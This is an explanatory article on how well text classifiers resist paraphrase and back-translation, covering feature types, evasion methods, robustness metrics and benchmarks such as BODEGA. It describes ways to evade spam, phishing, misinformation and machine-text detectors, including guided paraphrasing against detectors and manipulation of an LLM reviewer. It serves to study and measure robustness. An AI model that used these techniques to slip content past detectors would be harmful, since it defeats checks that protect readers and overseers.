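# How well text classifiers withstand paraphrase and back-translation, by the features they use

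## What a classifier reads in a text and what rewording changes

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and news archives use them to sort articles by topic. Other classifiers try to identify who wrote an anonymous text, or to decide whether a person or a language model wrote it. Most classifiers learn from examples. A developer collects texts with known labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match those labels.

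Evasion means changing a text after the classifier has been trained so that it gets the wrong label. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists evasion among the attacks on deployed systems and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

Rewording a text is an obvious way to evade a classifier. A paraphrase rewords the text in the same language and aims to keep its meaning, so a human reader still gets the message, but the words the classifier relied on may be gone. Back-translation (or round-trip translation) has a similar effect and uses a machine translation system to translate the text into another language and back. How well a classifier withstands rewording depends a good deal on which features of the text it measures, and these features differ widely between classifiers.

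### From text to label

A classifier uses a feature map to turn a text into numbers and a decision rule to turn those numbers into a label. A feature is a measurable property of the text on which the classifier bases its decision, such as how often the word "free" occurs. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, write this as C(V(T(x))), where x is the original text, T the rewrite, V the feature map, and C the score that the decision rule gives to the label the attacker wants. The attacker controls only T, which can affect the label only by changing the output of V. If V counts words and ignores their order, shuffling the words in a sentence doesn't change the label.

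The simplest decision rule in wide use is linear. Every feature has a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes, the standard method of early spam filters, calculates the weights from word counts. A word's weight is log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)], so a word that is ten times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of log 10, about 2.3. A synonym that is equally common in both has a weight of log 1, which is 0. If a message scores 1.5 above the threshold, replacing the word with its synonym lowers the score to 0.8 below the threshold, and the filter lets the message through.

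Neural networks replace the sum with a much more complex function, but the condition for a successful attack is the same. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, state it for any number of classes. The classifier has a score function f for each label, and the attack works when f_target(x′) > f_i(x′) for every other label i, where x′ is the altered text. The features have then crossed the decision boundary, the surface on which two labels score equally. The correct label must also stay the same. Rewriting a spam advertisement as a shopping list may get it past the filter, but the attack doesn't succeed because the text is no longer spam.

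In the survey's formula, the attacker also looks for the smallest change that works, measured as the distance ‖x′ − x‖. This measure suits images, where slightly changing the brightness of some pixels leaves the picture looking the same, but it suits text badly. Inserting "not" into a sentence changes only one word but reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can change half the words and preserve it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) raises this objection to attacks that change feature values directly without producing actual text, and treats them as rough approximations of real rephrasing. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which covers both image attacks and small edits to spam messages, concludes that researchers have to test robustness for each kind of data and cannot infer it from accuracy on clean examples.

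This line of research began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described filtering as a game in which one player trains a classifier and the other alters spam to get it past the classifier, with a penalty for each alteration. They tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Under the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. It missed 408 when the simulated spammer could replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. This spammer knew every weight in the filter, and each swap carried the same penalty, even if the synonym fitted its sentence badly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that real spammers rarely have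 such knowledge, and studied one who learns by sending test messages. Their framework also allows different penalties for different changes, since removing the product's name should hurt a sales pitch more than removing most other words.

### Five kinds of features

Word n-grams are the simplest kind of feature. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words; a single word is a unigram and a pair is a bigram. The feature map records which n-grams from the training texts occur in a new text, or how often. Many systems then apply TF-IDF, which weights a term by how often it occurs in a text and discounts terms common to many texts. The feature lists get long. Lowd and Meek extracted almost 290,000 features, mostly single words, from 500,000 Hotmail messages.

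Style features are counts that reflect how somebody writes, largely regardless of subject. They include counts of function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, and character n-grams, which are short runs of letters like "ing". They are useful for recognising authors because few people monitor how often they use words like "of".

A named entity is a person, organisation, place, date or similar item that a text refers to by name. A classifier can use the names themselves or only the number of each type, but either way another program has to find them first. Most names have no synonyms, so a paraphrase usually keeps them, though it can replace them with descriptions ("the news agency" for "Reuters").

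Semantic representations are encodings designed to place texts of similar meaning close together. The usual form is the sentence embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the text. In principle, classifiers that use these encodings should withstand paraphrase well, because a faithful rewording should land near the original. Even a small shift can cross a decision boundary, however, and the encoding may reflect wording as well as meaning.

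Token probabilities come from a language model, which gives each token in a text (a word or a piece of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities over a text of N tokens, (1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens), measures how predictable the text is to that model. Detectors of machine-written text use this and similar measures, on the reasoning that language models mostly produce tokens that they and similar models rate as probable.

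The boundaries between the kinds are not clean. A list of unigrams contains function words and names, so a word-based classifier can end up relying on style or on entities without anybody having planned it. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a news report contains the sentence "The minister told Reuters on Monday that the bank would close", and a paraphrase turns it into "On Monday the minister said to Reuters that the bank was going to shut". Ignore capitals, list the distinct items of each type in both sentences, and divide the number they share by the number that occur in either:

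| Items compared | Shared / all | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 7/15 | 0.47 |
| Bigrams | 4/19 | 0.21 |
| Trigrams (runs of three words) | 1/20 | 0.05 |
| Named entities | 2/2 | 1.00 |

Longer n-grams are less likely to survive paraphrase, because replacing one word changes every n-gram that contained it. Changing the word order also breaks up n-grams. If the paraphrase had only moved "on Monday" to the front, all ten distinct words would have stayed, but the bigram overlap would still have dropped to 8/12.

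Of the seven shared words, three ("the", "on", "that") are function words and two are the names, which leaves "minister" and "bank" as the only ordinary vocabulary in common. A topic classifier that relied mostly on "bank" would still work on the paraphrase, while one that relied on "close" would lose all its evidence, even though the overlap figure is the same for both. The style counts also change, with "to" going from no occurrences in the original to two in the paraphrase. Nobody can work out the last two kinds of features by hand, and their values depend on which embedding model or language model computes them.

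### Kinds of rewrite

Some attacks change single characters instead of rewording the text. Once spam filters had learned the word "Viagra", spammers wrote "vi@gra", as Lowd and Meek recount in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The filter no longer recognizes the word, but a person can still guess it. Such edits can be effective, but Goyal and colleagues note that a spell-checker easily detects them, and a reader notices them as well. Rewording is harder to detect because it leaves ordinary, correctly spelled text.

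The mildest form of rewording is synonym substitution, which replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure. Lei and colleagues give the example of a sentence about liking to eat lunch in a cafe, where each word has a short list of replacements, such as "fancy", "love" and "adore" for "like". If each word of a ten-word sentence has three alternatives, the sentence has 4¹⁰ versions, or over a million, including the original. Some versions change the meaning, because the list for "lunch" includes "brunch", which is a different meal.

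A sentence paraphrase may also change the grammar and the order of the parts, as the bank example did. Lei and colleagues combined it with word substitution against neural networks of types that transformer models have since largely displaced. Rewording one sentence about prices changed the classification of a long, delighted review of a dog groomer from 100% positive to 100% negative. A story about a police chase went from 100% fake news to 77% real through edits such as "Guy" for "Man" and "drive-through" for "drive-thru", with all the street and city names intact. A legitimate message from a programming mailing list was classified as spam after a rewrite thatHAD changed "Please consult" before a book reference to "Contact", which told people to get in touch with the book's author. The police story also lost a detail, the back door through which the suspect tried to enter a house. Lei and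 colleagues report that human judges supported the quality of their altered texts, and most of these edits are harmless. Still, the method aims to preserve meaning but doesn't guarantee it, so somebody has to check each text.

Rewriting by a language model can change a text even more. The model can work on a whole passage at once, merge sentences, change the tone, and replace the writer's habits of phrasing with its own. For a detector that uses token probabilities, the change in phrasing habits could matter more than any particular word. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* uses such rewrites for defense, with a language model paraphrasing the malicious passages during training so that the detector also learns from reworded versions.

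Back-translation changes wording where the two languages don't match one to one, without anyone selecting the words to change. English "under control" becomes German "unter Kontrolle", which may come back as "in check". How much the text changes depends on the translation system and the intermediate language, so back-translation has only an approximate place in this order. A strong system going through a closely related language might return a sentence almost untouched, while a weak system or a distant language will change far more, sometimes including the meaning.

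Translating a text into another language without translating it back changes it the most. Nearly all the English n-grams disappear, along with the function words. Names may survive if the two languages share an alphabet, and a semantic representation may survive if its encoder handles both languages. Mixing languages, such as using Hindi nouns in an English sentence, has the same effect on part of the wording. The attacker loses some readers this way, because a phishing email in Spanish works only on people who read Spanish.

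### Labels about content and labels about origin

Whether a classifier has made a mistake on a reworded text depends on what the label refers to. A content label depends on what a text says. News topics are content labels, and so is phishing, the attempt to trick people into handing over passwords or money. A message that asks for a bank password is phishing in any wording, so a faithful paraphrase leaves the label true and a changed answer is simply an error. (Content labels have rough edges of their own. Hotmail users who volunteered to sort their mail disagreed about what counts as spam, and Lowd and Meek put part of their filters' apparent error rate down to that.)

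A provenance label depends on who or what produced the text, such as a particular author or a language model. A paraphrase can remove the evidence for such a label even when the label is still true. If a ghostwriter rewords a politician's speech, the politician's punctuation and favorite words may disappear even though every claim remains.

Rewording can also change which label is correct. Suppose a student has a language model write an essay and then rewrites each sentence by hand, or writes the essay herself and has the model rephrase it. In the second case, a detector that flags the essay as machine-written is arguably right, since the model chose the words. An experimenter therefore has to choose a labelling convention before counting errors. The simplest is to keep the label the text had before the rewrite, which makes the detector's answer in the second case a false alarm. Two studies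 with different conventions could report opposite results for the same behaviour.

Lowd and Meek weigh each change by how much it hurts the attacker, which explains why provenance is probably harder to protect than content. A phisher who removes the request for the password defeats the purpose of the email, so some of the evidence for a content label is hard to give up. An essay's argument doesn't depend on how often its author uses semicolons, so an attacker can remove that kind of evidence and leave the message almost unchanged.

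### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to send it inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know which features the system computes but not its parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

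Some classifiers return more information per query than others. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) studies classifiers that return a label and a probability, so an attacker can find the words that most affect the decision and concentrate the changes there. In *Label Forensics* (2025), an investigator trying to find out what a classifier's labels mean sees only the label. Without the probability, an observer can tell that a change mattered only when the label flips.

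Early work on spam suggests how much feedback from a filter helps an attacker. Lowd and Meek padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail rather than rewording them. An attacker with no access to the filter, only public word lists, could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. With test queries, 30 words were enough. Adding words drawn at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, presumably because so many spammers had already tried it.

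A spammer who learns from test messages may need to send a great many of them, though. Lowd and Meek studied such a spammer, looking for the fewest word changes that would get a given message past a filter. Over half the time the search ended within 17% of the true minimum, and its worst results were 50% above it. But the median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and the search never started in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. A mail provider might well notice a quarter of a million test messages. Lowd and Meek did not design the method to save queries, and they expected knowledge of the domain to reduce the number considerably.

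An attacker can paraphrase or back-translate a text without knowing anything about the classifier. One who can also query it can produce many rewrites of the same text and keep one that gets the wrong label, which is a much more severe test. The same classifier may therefore look robust when each text is back-translated once but fail badly against this kind of search.

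## How robustness is measured, within and across datasets

A classifier is robust to an attack if it performs nearly as well on the rewritten texts as on the originals. Researchers measure the drop in performance in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of ten for the same experiment. Studies also differ in which texts they rewrite, how many attempts they allow the attacker, and whether they check that the rewritten texts keep their meaning. Readers need these details to compare published figures.

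### Counting errors

Suppose a developer tests a phishing filter on 1,000 emails, 100 of them phishing. A program then paraphrases the phishing emails and the developer runs the test again. The numbers are invented:

| | Phishing flagged (TP) | Phishing missed (FN) | Legitimate flagged (FP) | Legitimate passed (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 |
| After | 40 | 60 | 20 | 880 |

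Accuracy is the share of emails labeled correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), and accuracy under attack is the same share after the rewrite. Here the rewrite lowers accuracy from 96% to 92%, which looks harmless.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged emails that really are phishing) with recall (the share of phishing that the filter catches). Its formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out the legitimate emails that passed. F1 falls from 0.80 on the clean emails to 0.50 on the attacked ones. The relative loss is (clean F1 − attacked F1) / clean F1, or 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%.

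The attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong afterwards. If the filter still misses the 20 phishing emails it missed at first, the attack flipped 40 of the 80 it had caught, a success rate of 50%. The same paraphrases therefore lower the filter's accuracy by 4 points, its F1 by 37.5% and its detections by half.

Accuracy barely changes because most of the emails are legitimate and the attacker didn't rewrite them. If there were only 100 legitimate emails, two of them wrongly flagged, the same attack would lower accuracy from 89% to 69%. Drops in accuracy therefore can't be compared between datasets with different shares of phishing, at least when the attacker rewrites only one class.

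The attack success rate can also mislead, because it ignores everything the classifier missed before the attack. A filter that catches only 10 of 100 phishing emails and loses one of them under attack has a rate of 10%. The filter in the table has a rate of 50%, but it still catches 40 emails under attack, while the first catches 9. The rate also can't be calculated from the table alone, because paraphrasing can expose emails the filter used to miss. If the paraphrases had hidden 44 emails and exposed 4, the table would look the same, but the rate would be 55%. If the attacker leaves the missed emails alone, accuracy on the attacked texts equals clean accuracy times (1 − attack success rate), here 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

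Measured robustness also depends on which texts are reworded. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model reword 262 truthful and deceptive statements, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. This leaves out borderline cases, which are presumably the easiest to flip, so a full test set might well give a higher attack success rate.

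### Scores and thresholds

AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores separate target texts from others, without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random target text scores above a random non-target text, P(S(target) > S(non-target)), with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of target texts that score above a strict threshold, set so that only 1% of non-target texts exceed it. It suits cases where a false alarm does real harm, such as wrongly accusing a student of cheating.

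Paraphrase can move AUROC and the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) in opposite directions. If a detector scores 70 of 100 machine-written texts above every human text and the other 30 below every human text, its AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR are both 0.70. If a paraphrase then moves all 100 texts to a score above 95% of the human texts but below the top 5%, AUROC rises to 0.95 and TPR at 1% FPR drops to zero. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found a smaller divergence in a real detector, Binoculars, whose AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 under paraphrase while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

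An experimenter has to set the threshold on clean text and then keep it fixed. Shill and Nandi calibrate on half of their clean human documents and measure everything on the other half. They criticize an earlier benchmark, DetectRL, for fitting a new threshold to every condition, because this hides any rise in false alarms.

A 1% threshold also depends on very few texts. The calibration half of the larger test has 720 human documents, so only about seven lie above the threshold, and a different sample could move it noticeably. To allow for this, Shill and Nandi compute a bootstrap confidence interval. They draw 1,000 random resamples of the data, refit the threshold each time, and take the range that covers 95% of the results.

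### Rewriting one class or both

In a one-sided evaluation, the experimenter rewrites only the target class, as in the phishing example. In a two-sided evaluation, both classes go through the same rewrite. For human texts H and machine-written texts M, with the subscript a for the versions after an attack, Shill and Nandi write the difference as:

- one-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))
- two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

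Inserting invisible characters into only the machine-written text raised one detector's AUROC from 0.75 to almost 1.00, while inserting them into both classes lowered it to 0.58. The characters raised the score of any text that contained them, so in the one-sided test the detector was separating altered texts from unaltered ones. At its old threshold, it flagged 98% of the altered human documents.

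Back-translation could have the same effect. If the experimenter back-translates only the phishing emails, and phrases typical of translation software raise the filter's score, the filter will look robust. In use, it would flag legitimate emails from customers who write with translation software.

The right design depends on who rewords texts in practice. If only attackers do, the one-sided test is realistic. But many ordinary writers use grammar checkers, translators and language models, and a test that never rewords their texts can't estimate how often the classifier will flag them. For provenance labels, the two-sided design also has the labelling problem from the previous section, because a human essay paraphrased by a language model is partly machine-written. Inserting invisible characters avoids this problem because it leaves the author's words unchanged.

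A two-sided test applies the same rewriting procedure to every text, regardless of whether this raises or lowers the classifier's scores. The deception study rewrote both truthful and deceptive statements, but its test was not two-sided in this sense because each rewrite was an attempt to make the classifier wrong.

### Average case, worst case and transfer

Most experiments report an average, the share of rewrites that evade the classifier. A worst-case measure counts a text as a failure if any of its rewrites evades the classifier. If each rewrite evades with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1 and ten rewrites, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. A classifier that withstands 90% of rewrites may therefore fail on about two-thirds of texts, and with 50 rewrites per text it would fail on nearly all of them.

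Rewrites of the same text are rarely independent, however. A text near the decision boundary may fall to all ten, and one far from it to none. In the extreme case, one text in ten falls to every rewrite and the rest never do, and then the worst case is 10% as well. Real classifiers lie somewhere between these figures, so an experimenter has to measure the worst case and report how many rewrites went into it. (A spammer doesn't even have to find out which version works. He can send all ten and leave the sorting to the filter.)

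Every classifier can be tested on the same fixed set of ten rewrites prepared in advance. Many attack programs instead search for a rewrite that fools one particular model, and they may find one that a fixed set would miss. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, give an example in which a small neural network had labelled a sentence about the Trump administration and Russia as propaganda with 95% certainty. An attack program called BERT-ATTACK tried 26 variants and found that changing the opening word from "Despite" to "Given" switched the label to "no propaganda", with 55% certainty.

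A text found by searching for a way to fool one classifier may not fool any other. If it does, the attack transfers. Transfer matters because an attacker can train a substitute classifier, query it without limit, and send only the finished text to the real target. Limiting queries to the target wouldn't prevent this.

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) used one detector of machine-written text to guide a paraphraser, then tested whether other detectors could identify the results. Whichever trained detector served as the guide, the paraphrases could evade any of the deployed detectors in the study. One of these, RADAR, had been trained with paraphrased text. It caught more machine-written text after plain paraphrase than before, but significantly less after guided paraphrase, so a test with plain paraphrases alone would have missed this weakness.

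Attacks that transfer between detectors of machine-written text may not transfer between classifiers that use features as different as word counts and sentence embeddings. Testing this requires searching for rewrites that fool a classifier using one kind of feature, then trying them on classifiers that use the other kinds.

### Whether attacked texts keep their meaning

If a rewrite changes what a text says, a content classifier's new label may be correct. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm. TextFooler changed a film review's praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new label.

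Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. A grammar checker found that 38% of the altered texts contained new errors.

They then tightened TextFooler's rules. The minimum similarity between the vectors of swapped words rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the sentence embeddings before and after the swaps had to have a similarity of at least 0.98, and the swaps could not introduce any errors that the grammar checker detected. The target was BERT, a language model trained further on each classification task. Across five datasets, TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The raters now agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. Most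 of the drop came from the rule on word similarity. Removing that rule brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They studied four word-swapping methods for attacking BERT, using news articles and Yelp reviews. For each method, crowd workers rated 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 with some of the surrounding text, on a scale from 1 to 7. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack counted as valid only if all its swaps did. TextFooler did best, with just under a quarter of its swaps rated valid.

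Hauser and colleagues extrapolated the 96% to 99% figure from these ratings; nobody rated whole attacked texts. They estimate the share of valid attacks as Σ p(i) qⁱ, where p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words and q is the share of swaps that are valid. If q is a quarter, a one-word attack is valid 25% of the time, a two-word attack 6% and a three-word attack under 2%. The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. If some texts have good synonyms for their words and others don't, the valid swaps will cluster in the same texts, and the share of valid attacks will be higher than the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues expect the true share to be lower than their estimate, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. They also point out that the strict limits of Morris and colleagues rule out some swaps that raters accept, so part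 of the 70-point drop must come from blocking valid attacks.

A larger study found a much smaller effect. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed original and attacked reviews to 378 people and asked whether each was positive or negative. The participants gave the dataset's label to 72% of the attacked texts and 89% of the originals. The paper reports that people would put 28% of the attacked texts in a different class, but this includes mistakes that readers also make on originals. The attacks seem to account for about 17 points. Results also differed widely across the nine attacks. For two of them, participants agreed with the dataset's label 55% of the time, little better than guessing. For TextFooler, they agreed 86% of the time, not significantly less than for the originals.

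Hauser and colleagues estimate that TextFooler preserves meaning in about 4% of its successful attacks, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it preserves the label in 86%. These figures are compatible because a review can lose half its details and still be a complaint. Whether the classifier made a mistake depends on the label, so on this evidence most of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers were real errors. Meaning matters more to an attacker with a message to deliver, and so does looking natural. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study recognized 60% of the attacked texts as computer-altered.

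Morris and colleagues also mention that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label when the classifier has to separate modern from early modern English.

It is less clear whether these findings carry over to paraphrases by current language models, because the attacks in all three studies replace words one at a time. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) searched for paraphrases of paper abstracts that would manipulate an automatic reviewer's scores. On a sample of 64 abstracts, human raters found these paraphrases about as faithful and natural as ordinary ones. This result concerns the quality of the paraphrases, not how well a classifier would withstand them, since the target was a language model acting as a reviewer. Recent word-level attacks still produce awkward text. *LBA* (2026), which studies attackers who see only the label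 and may send few queries, had GPT-4o judge the fluency of attacked film reviews, and the five attacks it compared scored between 28% and 38%.

### BODEGA and comparison across datasets

Most attack studies use their own dataset, classifier and rules, so their results are hard to compare. Przybyła and colleagues built the BODEGA benchmark to make results comparable for misinformation detection. It has four tasks, eight attacks and four classifiers: a small recurrent network trained from scratch (BiLSTM), BERT, and two sizes of Google's 2024 Gemma model.

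Each attacked text gets a score that multiplies three numbers. The first is 1 if the classifier changed its answer and 0 otherwise. The second is a similarity of meaning between 0 and 1, estimated by a neural network called BLEURT. The third is a similarity of spelling, 1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text). The benchmark score is the average over all attacked texts, and a high score means a vulnerable classifier. The table gives the best score that any attack reached when the attacker tried only to make non-credible texts pass as credible:

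| Task | Text | Training texts | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | Whole articles | 60,235 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | Single sentences | 12,675 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | Claim and Wikipedia evidence | 172,763 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | Twitter threads | 8,694 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

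The small network was the most vulnerable on every task. Among the larger models, having more parameters didn't reliably improve robustness. On fact checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, even though Gemma was the more accurate classifier. But Gemma 7B was by far the most robust of the four models on hyperpartisan news.

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are no less vulnerable. The warning is fair, but the evidence is weak for some tasks. The propaganda test contains roughly 120 sentences with the relevant label, so a gap of 0.03 between two models could easily be due to chance. The models also differed in training as well as size, because fine-tuning adjusted only a small part of the Gemma models.

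The ranking of the tasks depends on the attacker's goal. When any change of answer counted as a success, rumour detection was the hardest task to attack, with a best attack score of 0.20 against BERT. When the attacker only had to disguise rumours that BERT had recognized, the best score was 0.39, presumably because it is much harder to make an ordinary thread look like a rumour. The rumour test also combines the attack with a change of news event, since the training threads concern five events and the attacked threads a sixth.

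The BODEGA score is a poor guide for whole-sentence paraphrase. SCPN, one of the eight attacks, paraphrases entire sentences and was trained on text back-translated through Czech. It changed the classifier's answer on 82% of the hyperpartisan articles but scored 0.00. Its paraphrases were bad, with an average meaning similarity of 0.09. But even a perfect paraphrase would score poorly if its spelling differed greatly from the original's, because a spelling similarity of 0.3 caps the total at 0.3. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which uses BODEGA to test rewordings by language models, notes that the three factors can also be read separately, and that is the sensible approach for paraphrase.

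Przybyła and colleagues also checked 80 attacked texts by hand, the 20 with the highest scores in each task, and judged that 82.5% had kept their meaning well enough. Because they were chosen for their high scores, these texts were probably better than average. Long texts gave the attacker an advantage, because changing one unimportant sentence in a news article left its message intact. Small changes mattered more in fact checking, where one attack made a true claim false by changing a film's year from 1986 to 1987.

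A shared task in 2024 showed how far the automatic score can go wrong on such texts. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, added a fifth task on COVID-19 tweets and a RoBERTa model whose training had included attacked texts, and six teams competed. Human judges then rated 100 successful attacks from each team, all on fact checking against the RoBERTa model. Multiplying a team's success rate by the share of its attacks that kept the meaning gives a rough estimate of how many texts it attacked successfully and faithfully:

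| Team | Main method | BODEGA score | Answer changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replacing and removing words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replacing words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters, splitting words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replacing words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike letters, replacing words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
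| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The judges ranked the teams in almost the reverse of the automatic order. The two teams with the best automatic scores had mostly changed the facts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which describes the TextTrojaners attack, gives a likely reason. The attack picked replacements that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The judges found that 63% of the texts it produced had changed meaning and another 30% made no sense.

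The judges sometimes disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a single word matters more in fact checking than in any other task. The figures therefore shouldn't be generalized to news articles or reviews. But they suggest that high success rates for word replacement on factual claims need a human check before they count as evidence of a weak classifier.

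### A fair comparison of features

To compare kinds of features, an experimenter should change only the features. All the classifiers should learn from the same texts and, where possible, use the same decision rule, such as a linear one. If one study tests naive Bayes on word counts and another tests a fine-tuned transformer, the features, decision rule and model size all differ. Training data can also greatly affect robustness. When Hauser and colleagues added texts with similar word swaps to BERT's training data, up to two-thirds of the attacks stopped working.

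Every classifier should also be tested on the same stored set of paraphrases and back-translations, covering both classes. Human raters should label a sample of originals and rewrites without knowing which is which, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, so that the experimenter can subtract the raters' ordinary errors.

Researchers can then run a search attack against each classifier, with the same number of queries and the same limits on what the attack may change. Morris and colleagues show that unequal limits can distort a comparison. TextFooler had appeared to be a better attack than the genetic algorithm because its limits were looser. Under equal limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often but needed over 40 times as many queries.

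Because all the classifiers are tested on the same texts, they can be compared with a paired test, which is often much more sensitive. Suppose that out of 400 rewritten texts, a word-count classifier gets 300 right and an embedding classifier gets 320 right. If these results came from two separate samples, the five-point gap could be chance. McNemar's test uses only the texts that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If the word-count classifier alone is right on 10 texts and the embedding classifier alone on 30, the test statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If those counts are 60 and 80, the statistic is only 2.9, and the same five-point gap is not statistically significant.

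Small samples also make single figures imprecise. In the phishing example, a success rate of 40 out of 80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 61%. For figures like the relative loss of F1, the bootstrap works if each resample keeps a text together with all its rewrites. Treating ten paraphrases of one email as independent observations makes the interval too narrow. Training results also vary by chance, so each classifier needs several runs. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on Bangla text, lists its single training run as a limitation and calls repeated runs the most important next step for its statistics.

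For a general claim about a kind of feature, the number of datasets matters more than the number of texts. Even if embeddings beat word counts on all four datasets tested, the result could be chance, since a coin toss for each dataset would give one of the two all four wins one time in eight. Studies should report results for each dataset separately, since an average can hide a reversal like the one for Gemma 7B on hyperpartisan news.

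A classifier trained on one dataset should be tested on the unaltered texts of another before it is tested on paraphrases of them. Suppose a filter has an F1 of 0.90 on mail from its own company, 0.70 on another company's mail, and 0.60 on that mail after paraphrase. Paraphrase accounts for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss, and the change of company accounts for the other 0.20.

Results for short and long texts should be reported separately because length affects both the classifier and the attacker. A long article gives the classifier more evidence, but it also gives the attacker more words to try. In BODEGA, BERT-ATTACK sent an average of 910 queries per news article and 76 per propaganda sentence, and it changed the classifier's answer on 90% of the articles and 72% of the sentences. Length can also reveal the label if one class tends to be longer. When Shill and Nandi studied short texts, they cut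 the human documents to the same lengths as the machine-written ones.

Comparisons across languages need the same care, because an attack's success depends on the tools available for each language. In *destroR*, one word-swapping attack hardly worked on Bangla because the multilingual model that proposed replacement words rarely found any that both fit the sentence and changed the classifier's answer. A low success rate in such a case may have little to do with how robust the classifiers are. Back-translation depends just as much on the translation system, so comparing languages would require checking the quality of the rewrites in each one, preferably with native speakers. *destroR* relied on an automatic similarity score, which can overestimate how well very short Bangla texts keep their meaning.

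## Word n-grams

A paraphrase does the most harm to a classifier that uses word n-grams when it removes heavily weighted n-grams and leaves little other evidence in the text.

### TF-IDF with a linear classifier

TF-IDF gives a term the value tf × log(N / df), where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the text, N the number of training texts, and df the number of training texts that contain it. In a collection of 10,000 emails, a word that occurs in every email gets log 1, or zero, while one that occurs in 100 of them gets log 100, or about 4.6, per occurrence. The exact formula varies between programs, and many also rescale the values so that long and short texts are comparable.

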